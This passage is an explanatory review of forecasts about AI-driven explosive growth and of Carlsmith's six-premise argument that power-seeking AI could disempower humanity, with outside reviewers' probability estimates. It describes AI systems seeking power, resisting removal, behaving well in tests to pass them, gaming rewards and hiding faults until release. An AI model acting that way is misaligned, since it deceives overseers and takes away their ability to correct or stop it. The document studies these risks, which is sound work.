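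Another reviewer found Davidson's assessment quite reasonable. This economist took $4 billion a year as a rough ceiling on what one person could consume, based on the growth of Bill Gates's fortune. Starting from an average income of about $23,000, everyone on Earth would reach that ceiling after 46 years of 30% annual growth, or after 600 years or more at 2%. The reviewer therefore found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable, but had trouble seeing what would drive it after that.

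Korinek questioned the use of gross world product as the measure, because it counts what people consume and what they invest in order to consume later. He imagined two islands that trade with each other, one belonging to humans, who sell oil, and the other to AI systems, which sell services. Output on the AI island almost doubles every year, while the humans enjoy some marvellous new services but pay more and more for energy, and their statistics show only modest growth. Korinek regarded something like this as one of his central scenarios. If he is right, AI could transform the world without meeting Davidson's test or Cotra's definition, and slow growth in the statistics would be a poor reason to dismiss it.

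The four economists disagreed about the odds, but all took the mechanism seriously, and none thought the absence of such growth in the past ruled it out. Those who discussed how long such growth could continue expected it to be temporary. Jones and the reviewer with the daughter both thought AI might accelerate growth through research. Their doubts were mainly about how much of this would become output that people want, and how soon.

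### How much the remaining human work matters

Davidson and Jones came closest to testing their disagreement numerically in an exchange about partial automation. Each calculated what would happen to income per person if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones found that it would rise by only 50%, while Davidson found that it would quadruple.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. At zero, extra output from one task is useless without more from the others, as with left and right shoes. Davidson used two-thirds, which he understood to be a standard value, and his answer is correct if people stay in their old jobs. On the same calculation, Jones's 50% requires an elasticity of about 0.37. If the people whose work AI takes over move to the remaining tasks, output doubles even at an elasticity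 of zero, because twice as many people then do the tasks that limit output.

Erdil and Besiroglu included this movement of workers in their review, which Open Philanthropy supported financially. If f is the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, and the other tasks get as much input as anyone could want, output rises by a factor of

**f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)**

where ρ is a negative number that comes from the elasticity. An elasticity of one-half makes ρ equal to −1. The formula gives these multiples of the original output:

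| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 2/3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 25% | 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 |

Erdil and Besiroglu drew attention to the hundredfold gain and suggested that an elasticity below about one-third would prevent massive increases. By their own formula, that is true only if people must keep doing a large share of the tasks. If they must do only 10%, the gain is at least tenfold at any elasticity. The share people must keep doing therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged having no good information about that share. Their evidence for the elasticity is also indirect, because the range they cite, 0.45 to 0.87, describes how easily capital replaces labour in the whole American economy, not how easily one task substitutes for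 another.

These are one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. A hundredfold increase over 18 years is about 30% a year, but over 50 years it is less than 10%. A fourfold increase can sustain 30% growth for only about five years. The table also assumes unlimited machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could then have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. For that reason, they considered this argument weaker than their others.

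In a separate calculation, they left out new ideas and asked whether adding enough AI workers could by itself produce explosive growth. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, they put the cost of hardware and electricity for one AI worker at about $15,000, not including a robot body. Growth then exceeds 30% if the economy saves and invests at least 20% of its output, which many countries do. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They expected hardware prices to fall fast enough to offset that tenfold increase in cost in about eight years.

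Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent an explosion. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers carried both abroad until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. This example is of limited help because Britain was trying to keep an advantage from its rivals, whereas a government worried about AI would be restraining its own industry. In the revised version, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, several times Davidson's lower limit, and warned against placing much confidence in the figure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) described both their review and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments but limited in method.

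### What would separate the two sides

Jones proposed going through the goods and services that people buy and identifying those that are essential to their standard of living and hardest to automate. Someone could then do the same for the steps in scientific research. This would give an estimate of the share left to people, which matters so much in the table above. The other missing number would come from estimates of how easily people substitute one task for another, not just capital for labour.

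Statistics might also give some warning of explosive growth. Before the Industrial Revolution had much effect on total output, manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed seven tests of whether information technology was driving the American economy towards explosive growth, using measures such as wages, productivity and the share of income going to owners of capital. On data up to 2014, five tests pointed away from it. The other two pointed towards it, but the trends were so slow that a simple extrapolation put it around 2100. Korinek likewise saw no clear sign that technology had been replacing labour at an increasing rate. Davidson accepted that this evidence made explosive growth before 2040 less likely, but thought it was only weak evidence about the second half of the century.

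If AI makes legal advice or software nearly free and people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, Jones's pattern is continuing. Davidson's view would gain support if AI began to design and run the factories that make chips, robots and power stations with few people involved, since output could then buy more workers directly.

Slow growth during the early stages of automation would be weak evidence for either side, because both expect it. At an elasticity of one-half, automating the first 50% of tasks multiplies output by 4, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by another 25. If Davidson is right, most of the acceleration comes late, after a long period in which the economy looks much as Jones would predict.

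## A structured argument: six premises from capable AI to catastrophe

Davidson's report on growth left open whether AI that could transform the economy would be safe. Carlsmith (2021) took up that question for Open Philanthropy in April 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* set out the case for catastrophe as six premises and gave each a probability. Together they implied about a 5% chance that by 2070 people would permanently lose control of the world to AI systems. Carlsmith called the figure "highly-unstable" and said his main aim was to lay out the argument so that people could disagree with it productively.

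Garfinkel had complained that people kept worrying about AI while their reasons changed. Carlsmith saw some of this but thought the basic idea had stayed much the same for him and others he knew. The idea was that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were faulty, might have reason to take power from people. He tried to state it without the parts of older versions that critics had found weakest, such as the assumption that an AI system maximizes some mathematical measure of success.

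### Which systems, and what kind of failure

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, plan as agents and are strategically aware.

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. An AI that could out-negotiate the best humans would probably qualify, but a chess program does not, because winning at chess brings little power. This standard is less demanding than AGI, since a system can meet it while being useless at most jobs.

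Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person who wants to go to New York does this by buying a flight, checking when it leaves and getting up early to pack. A thermostat doesn't do this, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it chose those words to bring about some result it was pursuing.

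A planner is strategically aware if its model of the world is good enough to show how gaining or losing power would affect its plans. An office worker is strategically aware if she understands that the password to the company's bank account would give her many options, which she would lose if she were fired. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

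An APS system is dangerous in Carlsmith's sense if it tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. In a March 2022 talk at Harvard, Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who cleverly steals the company's money. The first employee lacks skill, and only the second, who is trying to do the wrong thing, is misaligned.

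An AI can be misaligned without seeking power. Suppose a flaw in the objectives of an AI that runs an electricity grid makes it supply only one of two towns during certain storms. This might do a lot of harm, but the operators could notice and correct it. The AI would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it. Carlsmith thought power-seeking explained why AI might be more dangerous than other technology, such as nuclear power, where fallout from an accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

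He was concerned with how a system behaves in the situations it actually encounters. A cashier who would empty an unlocked safe but never comes across one costs the shop nothing. Developers can therefore make a system's objectives harmless over a wide range of situations, or keep the system out of situations where its objectives would cause harm.

### Why a faulty objective would lead to power-seeking

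Carlsmith connects unintended objectives to power-seeking through a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. In his version, if an APS system sometimes plans in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too. Power is useful for almost any objective, practically by definition, so an agent pursuing an unintended objective usually has some reason to want more of it. A strategically aware agent can recognize that reason and act on it. Carlsmith's examples, taken from Bostrom, are staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.

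Carlsmith saw a simple form of this in an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, and neither team earned anything for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith noted that it was unclear how much planning these players did, and that nobody had tried to train them not to collect objects.

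The hypothesis is a prediction and could be false. Developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they see in training, and this may produce systems that never consider seeking power, even when their objectives are faulty in other ways. Carlsmith thought this would be excellent news but hard to achieve. Such a system would understand the world well enough to see that power would help, but would have to consistently ignore this while planning intelligently about everything else.

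One objection is that many clever people are not especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replied that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Few devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the effort is unlikely to pay off, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems will have a different history. But the argument rests on the usefulness of power, so it doesn't require AI systems to resemble humans. Carlsmith did take seriously a stronger version of this objection, which is that nobody was trying to remove the tendency as humans evolved, whereas AI developers will be.

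The argument shows that a system would have an incentive, but the incentive could be too weak to outweigh the risk of being caught. Carlsmith listed this step among those where his concepts were most likely to mislead. People might use "planning" loosely when they argue that AI systems will plan, and more strictly when they predict how planners will behave. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad challenged attempts to prove the hypothesis mathematically.

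### Feasibility and incentives

The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave this a 65% probability, based mainly on his own judgement of where AI was heading, which drew on Open Philanthropy's recent investigations and on expert opinion. In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was over 65%. In April 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040.

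Carlsmith cited a 2017 survey that showed how weak such forecasts can be. AI experts' median estimate of the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. When asked about the full automation of labour by that date, they gave 3% or 10%. Carlsmith put little weight on the exact figures but thought a probability below 10% for his premise would be oddly confident. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

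Carlsmith gave 80% to the second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build such systems once they can. His main reason is that they would be useful. Running a company, managing a series of experiments or winning an election requires choosing actions for their results in a complicated world. Planning might also emerge without anyone wanting it, or the cheapest way to automate many tasks might be to train a general agent and then adapt it. He counted this as an incentive too. Similarly, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

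Carlsmith left the remaining 20% for the possibility that planning may be less necessary than it seems. To replace a chief executive, a company might use one system to suggest plans, a second to predict earnings, a third to check whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the plan into tasks. None of them would be pursuing the company's success, although he pointed out that together they might amount to a single planner. He also thought people had often been wrong to predict that AI would need a human ability for a task just because humans use it.

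### The difficulty of alignment

Carlsmith's third premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build systems that would seek it but look attractive enough to use anyway. He gave this a 40% probability.

His case starts with two ways in which developers can fail to give a system the objective they want.

Trainers may reward something that only approximates the behavior they want. One AI player in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing. Another system, trained by human approval to grasp objects, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping them from the viewer's perspective. Mistakes like these are easy to fix in weak systems. But when a system understands more than its trainers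 do, their approval may become a much poorer guide to whether it has behaved well.

Even a perfect test of behaviour can select a system with the wrong objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will fail only when somebody puts the arrow elsewhere. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting things that used to go along with this, such as sex and status, and many use birth control. Carlsmith thought modern machine learning was especially prone to this problem because it works by searching for systems that do well on a test.

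Other technologies became safe after many crashes and explosions, but Carlsmith saw three reasons to doubt that AI would become safe the same way. Developers understand little about how a trained network produces its answers. A strategically aware system may behave well in tests in order to pass them. And a failure may spread like an escaped virus, leaving no chance to learn from it.

Computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered a simple form of the second problem in simulated evolution. He tested each mutated organism in isolation and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect the test and stop reproducing until it was over. When Ofria varied the test so that they could not detect it, they evolved to slow their reproduction at random, and some still escaped deletion.

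Even so, Carlsmith thought the premise more likely false than true. A system can be safe in practice without having perfect objectives. Developers could build specialists that are excellent at one kind of research but poor at hacking, or systems that care only about the next few minutes. They could also limit what a system is able to do, as an employer hires a contractor without giving him access to the company's account. Penalizing visible power-seeking in training might help a lot. Pretending to be safe requires a system to care about what happens after its release and to fool people watching for deception. Each of these measures has a weakness, however. Customers will want general systems that can manage long projects, and controls that hold a weak system may fail against a stronger one.

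### Why anyone would use a dangerous system

The fourth premise is that some APS systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave it a 65% probability.

Carlsmith had to explain why people would use such systems, since dangerous products are usually hard to sell. If developers could not stop cleaning robots from killing cats, they probably could not sell the robots profitably, and few cats would die. Boeing's failures with the 737 MAX cost it around $20 billion directly. He therefore worried less about systems that misbehave openly than about systems that behave well and are very useful until circumstances change.

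His example is a species of chimpanzee genetically engineered to be more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and will design vaccines, clean energy technology or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. They do not care about helping humans and would take power if that brought them more of what they like. In the middle of a pandemic, people would press the laboratory to use the chimpanzees. A candidate who refused their advice might lose a Senate race to one who accepted it. Even if the chimpanzees cooperate sincerely at first, each new use gives them more influence and opportunities.

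Several pressures would have the same effect with AI. A company that releases a risky system keeps the profit while everyone shares the danger, as with carbon emissions. A developer that spends more time on safety may fall behind one that spends less. As more organizations become able to build APS systems, at least one is more likely to be reckless or mistaken. Finally, a system whose goals would be served by release has a reason to hide its faults. Carlsmith acknowledged that such reasoning proves too much if applied carelessly: drug companies also race to be first, but regulation, liability and market pressure keep most of them from abandoning safety.

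The main reason to doubt the premise is the possibility of warning shots, early failures that people notice and can correct. Garfinkel had argued that if AI progresses gradually and the danger is real, people should see signs of it well before a disaster. Carlsmith agreed that warning shots were likely, and partly for that reason left a 35% chance that the premise was false. But he gave three reasons not to rely on them. First, people may recognize a problem without being able to solve it, or may fix only the symptom. For example, punishing a system for lying can teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Second, more capable systems will make fewer visible mistakes even if their objectives have not improved, so a decline in warning shots could be misleading. Third, some developers will go ahead despite the warnings. Similarly, emissions remained a problem in 2021, although scientists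 had first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

### From large failures to the loss of control

The fifth premise is that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. If AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, then testing, regulation and self-interest have failed to stop them, and the reasons may remain. The technical problem may be unsolved, and anyone who stops using risky systems may lose ground to people who keep them. Misaligned systems could also behave well for years after release, until some other disruption makes it worthwhile to misbehave.

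On the other hand, damage equal to six hurricanes is still very far from the end of human control. A system good at hacking has to beat the defences of its own time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. It may need laboratories, workers or chip factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Frightening failures could also lead to bans and treaties that seemed impossible before. Carlsmith noted that accidents had contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people had refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

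Carlsmith's argument does not require a sudden leap in AI ability. Many earlier accounts described AI that improves itself and rapidly outgrows all rivals. Carlsmith separated this picture into five claims and assumed none of them: that progress will be fast, that it will break with past trends, that one group will get far ahead, that AI will speed up AI research explosively, and that one system will rewrite itself. Each could raise the danger by leaving less time to react, but misaligned systems could also gain influence gradually as people hand over more work to them.

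For a similar reason, catastrophe would not require a single dominant AI. No person or government rules the Earth, and humans compete fiercely, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to it. If most of the strongest AI systems sought power in unintended ways and ran most of science and industry, people could likewise have no say, even if the systems had different goals and fought among themselves. This answers one of Garfinkel's objections from 2018, that one system was unlikely to leap so far ahead of the rest. But it makes the fifth premise harder to picture, because Carlsmith cannot point to one decisive event at which people lose. He lists ways systems might gain power, from theft to political influence, but does not argue in detail that any combination would be enough.

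The sixth premise is that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave this a 95% probability but admitted that he had not thought about it much. One objection is that the systems in charge might create a good future, for example because any sufficiently intelligent mind comes to see what is right. He was unconvinced, because a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty if it became more intelligent. He left open the possibility that some AI systems will deserve rights and a share of power, but wanted people to decide this deliberately and not have it forced on them.

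### Multiplying the premises

The final estimate is the product of the six probabilities:

**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05**

| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Probability that this and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% | 21% |
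| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure in the middle column is correct only on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for disempowerment is the probability in a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. Without that assumption, the probability of disempowerment as seen from 2021 was only 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures. A reader who multiplied by 5.4% instead of 40% would count the doubts about the first four premises twice, and the result would fall to 0.7%.

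Treating the premises as independent causes a less obvious error, because learning that alignment is hard should also make a reader more worried about what happens later. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the third and fifth premises each have a probability of 70%, and if it is easy, each has 10%. Each premise then has an average probability of 40%, and multiplying the averages gives a 16% chance that both are true. The correct figure is 25%, the average of 49% (70% × 70%) and 1% (10% × 10%). With Carlsmith's other four probabilities unchanged, the risk of catastrophe would be 8% instead of 5%.

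Carlsmith knew that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, and that a long list of steps can make an event seem less likely than it is, an error Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. As a partial check, Carlsmith combined the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He conceded that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

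Fairly modest disagreements about two premises can change the result a lot. Someone who gives 80% instead of 40% to both the difficulty of alignment and the disempowerment of humanity gets a 21% risk, while someone who gives 10% to each gets 0.3%, even if they agree on everything else in the argument. When Carlsmith used his own high-end figures throughout, he got about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. The structure helps two people find where they disagree, but it helps them much less in deciding who is right.

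The product is also a lower limit on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false. A dangerous system might escape before anyone decided to release it, or a researcher might build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also had two general doubts that favored a lower estimate. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

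### The later revision

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in a note added to the report. The note gives no reasons and no new figures for the individual premises. Greater confidence that APS systems will arrive cannot explain the whole change, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain and the others unchanged. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or have given more weight to catastrophes that do not fit all six.

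A year later, in an essay on how people change their minds about AI, Carlsmith wrote that he now gave less weight to his gut feeling, which made doom seem less likely than his explicit reasoning did. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he used the newest ones. He argued that if people can predict that better AI will frighten them, they should already be more worried. This may help to explain his change of view, but he did not give it as the reason for the 2022 figure.

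He also condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025.

### What the argument leaves out

The 5% covers only disasters in which AI systems themselves seek power. It excludes catastrophes that AI systems cause in other ways. It also excludes people using obedient AI to seize power or build weapons, although many of the methods Carlsmith describes, such as hacking and political manipulation, would serve a small group of humans equally well. The total risk from AI could therefore be considerably higher than his estimate, even for someone who accepts all six probabilities.

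Carlsmith also set aside what anyone could do to reduce the risk, and how such work would compare with work on other problems. Garfinkel had pressed the first question in 2018. A grantmaker who accepts a 5% risk still needs to know how much of it a grant could remove. Spending $100 million to reduce the risk from 5% to 4.9% would be an extraordinary bargain by most standards, but the six premises give no reason to expect that reduction rather than none.

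## Twelve outside reviews and a panel of superforecasters

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's judgement, so Open Philanthropy asked other people to estimate probabilities for the same six premises. Carlsmith (2021) published the first ten reviews that December in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with his replies to some of them. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

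Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo make forecasts about AI, and Neel Nanda does technical research on AI safety. An engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist wrote anonymous reviews. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

The standard form of review was a questionnaire called *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which Garfinkel answered at great length. Reviewers summarized the argument in their own words, commented on each step, and gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. A footnote explained these probabilities in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than win $10,000 if the event happens.

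The form also listed Carlsmith's own probabilities, which reviewers had already seen in the report. Aschenbrenner (2021), in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, said he was less immersed in the AI debate and adopted three of Carlsmith's six figures. Four reviewers gave exactly Carlsmith's 80% for the premise about incentives, which may be partly because they had seen his answer. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, mostly discussed Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version but also made quick estimates for all six premises.

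| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
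| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* | *5%* |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
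| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | none | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. The median is close to 3%, but the ordinary average is about 17%, and 85% of that comes from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland. A geometric average, which treats a move from 1% to 2% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, gives 1%. All three are defensible, and choosing between them means deciding how much weight to give a few very confident people.

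None of these averages estimates what experts in general believe, because the reviewers were not a random sample. Two more reviewers with Soares's views would have doubled the median to about 6%. The answers are more useful for finding which premises people disagree on.

### Where the totals diverge

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, although he was more confident that APS systems will be feasible and slightly more confident that losing control to them would be a catastrophe. His 0.1% estimate for the difficulty of alignment lowers the result by a factor of 400, and his 0.5% for disempowerment by another factor of 80. His other estimates together account for the remaining factor of seven.

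Wallace's total is lower than Carlsmith's only because he gave APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If they do become feasible by then, his answers imply a 17% chance that they will disempower humanity, about twice the 8% implied by Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner also expected such systems later than Carlsmith, and calculated that his total would rise from 0.5% to 1.3% on Carlsmith's timeline. The order of the reviewers in the table would therefore change if they all agreed on when APS systems will arrive.

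Garfinkel's overall estimate is 13 times lower than Carlsmith's because he gave lower probabilities to five of the six premises, each by less than a factor of three. He had wanted someone to write out the case at length, and he called Carlsmith's report, which did so, much clearer than almost all other writing on misaligned AI. He said it reassured him that debate about the subject could make progress. The section on why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind the most.

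Even so, his 0.4% is within the 0.1% to 1% range he gave in 2020 for an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century. The two estimates cover different periods and dangers, but they provide no evidence that the report made him much more worried.

Garfinkel also thought the central prediction was still vague. He could imagine AI systems killing or imprisoning everyone, but was unsure which milder outcomes would count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. His example was a world run by digital copies of human brains, which might have come about through voluntary trade. Carlsmith called this an edge case that could well matter in practice. Garfinkel would also have preferred to skip the premise about $1 trillion of damage, because such damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy, which imply very different things about future danger.

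### Whether people would stop a misaligned system

Aschenbrenner expected people to correct most failures before they became catastrophic. He pointed out that the world already contains powerful agents whose objectives many people dislike, such as the Chinese state and Amazon, and that competitors and institutions keep them in check. An APS system would likewise have to compete with many other AI systems. Some would specialize in defending computers, and rival armies would use their AI systems against each other. If a system started causing havoc, governments could stop shipments of chips or bomb its data centres. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that so many different systems would fail in the same way and work together to hide it.

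Carlsmith repeated his point that rival AI systems could hold one another in check while people lost all influence, for example if each system tried to maximize clicks on a different website. The outcome depends on whether people, with the tools they control, can keep up. They could do so by building APS systems that are safe and as capable as the dangerous ones. Other advantages, such as control over chips, might be enough for a while, but Carlsmith doubted they would last if the dangerous systems kept improving.

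He also explained why many systems might fail together without coordinating. If nobody knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Because training a system takes far more computation than running it, a rogue system would not need a large share of the world's chips to be a serious threat.

Carlsmith's reply shows that rivalry between machines isn't enough, but it doesn't show that people would fall behind. Whether they would depends on how much more useful APS systems are than AI without planning or strategic awareness. In reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith considered a large advantage highly plausible but not guaranteed, and agreed that people should question it. Neither tried to estimate its size.

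Aschenbrenner and Soares both used the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence of how governments would respond to an AI disaster, but reached opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner noted that authorities had suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and that no country had sped up vaccine testing by deliberately infecting volunteers, which he thought could have saved six months or more. He concluded that societies are far too cautious about new technology and would probably shut down an AI system that went wrong. Soares described the pandemic as a warning that had cost $10 trillion, and predicted that governments still would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that if governments could not stop a handful of academics, they would not stop an industry with enormous profits at stake.

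As counterexamples, Carlsmith reminded Aschenbrenner of the same virus research, and Soares of the reaction against nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He told Soares that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and governments had to turn off the whole internet to stop it, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares conceded that such an event might be enough, but he did not expect one, because he thought very few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had raised a similar doubt with Aschenbrenner about failures frightening enough to cause a worldwide halt. The pandemic can't settle this disagreement, which is mainly about how quickly AI systems go from harmless to unstoppable.

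Aschenbrenner put only a 50% probability on the premise that losing control would be a catastrophe, partly because he was optimistic that people would correct faulty systems. He reasoned that if people stopped any system with obviously terrible goals, those that did take over would mostly have goals that were slightly wrong. His example was an AI that maximizes economic output, properly understood, but neglects opera. He also thought AI systems might develop better values than people have, since even a process as crude as evolution produced human morality. Carlsmith did not expect a system trained to maximize clicks to end up with anything like human morality. He thought that in most cases where people lost control of AI, they would have wanted to stop it but been unable to.

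### Whether the usefulness of power makes AI seek it

Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He agreed that power would help an agent achieve most goals it could have, but he doubted Carlsmith's further claim that planners with flawed objectives will seek power by default.

Garfinkel described a possible exception in which trainers punish an AI system whenever it does anything close to violence. They also punish it for walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training building has only one such door. In a new building the system still refuses to hurt anyone, but it uses the fire exits because it has learned to avoid only the original door. The system plans and is misaligned, but it does not seek power. Garfinkel saw no reason to think such cases would be rare. Carlsmith accepted the example as useful. He suggested that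 objectives to achieve an outcome lead to power-seeking more readily than rules about how to behave, and admitted that his report covered both and should be clearer about the difference.

Another of Garfinkel's examples was a toy car that can either start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine makes a huge number of routes possible, so it is the best choice for the vast majority of goals the car might have. But if trainers punish the car each time it starts the engine, it will soon learn to stay still, and adding more routes would not make this harder to teach. The number of goals for which power is useful is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to train a system not to seek power.

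The car doesn't plan, and Garfinkel agreed that planning might make a difference. He thought that if a system could learn to take over the world only by trial and error, somebody would notice its clumsy early attempts. A system that rehearsed in a simulation nobody could read might escape notice. Carlsmith worried more that trainers would reward good behaviour with a bad motive than that they would reward visibly bad behaviour. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge above all, realize that causing trouble would get it corrected, and behave perfectly until nobody could stop it.

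Garfinkel and Carlsmith meant different things by planning. Garfinkel meant using simulation to improve behaviour without new experience of the world. The Go program AlphaGo plans in this sense when it searches through possible sequences of moves, but he thought the neural network inside it, which responds to a position without searching, probably does not. Carlsmith meant predicting the effects of actions and choosing on that basis, which a network could in principle do in a single pass. After the reviews came out, Garfinkel wrote that they still did not understand each other on this point. Planning is part of the definition of an APS system, so at least one of Carlsmith's basic terms was still unclear to one of his most careful readers.

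Garfinkel asked which failures happen by accident. Someone could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces explosions. Aeroplanes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Garfinkel thought nobody yet knew whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash or exploding trousers. Carlsmith liked the example and agreed that the outlook would be much better if power-seeking turned out not to be a natural way for AI systems to fail.

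Wallace had a different reason to doubt that alignment would be difficult. He suspected that people would learn how an AI's goals work as they learned to build an APS system, and that they would give it goals by a less crude method than showing it training data. If he is right, anyone able to build such a system will also know how to control its goals. Carlsmith's report suggests the opposite, because developers can often train a network to do a task without understanding how the network does it. Wallace's objection therefore depends on APS systems requiring a different method, which fits his view that they are probably far off.

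### Thorstad's paper and Carlsmith's concession

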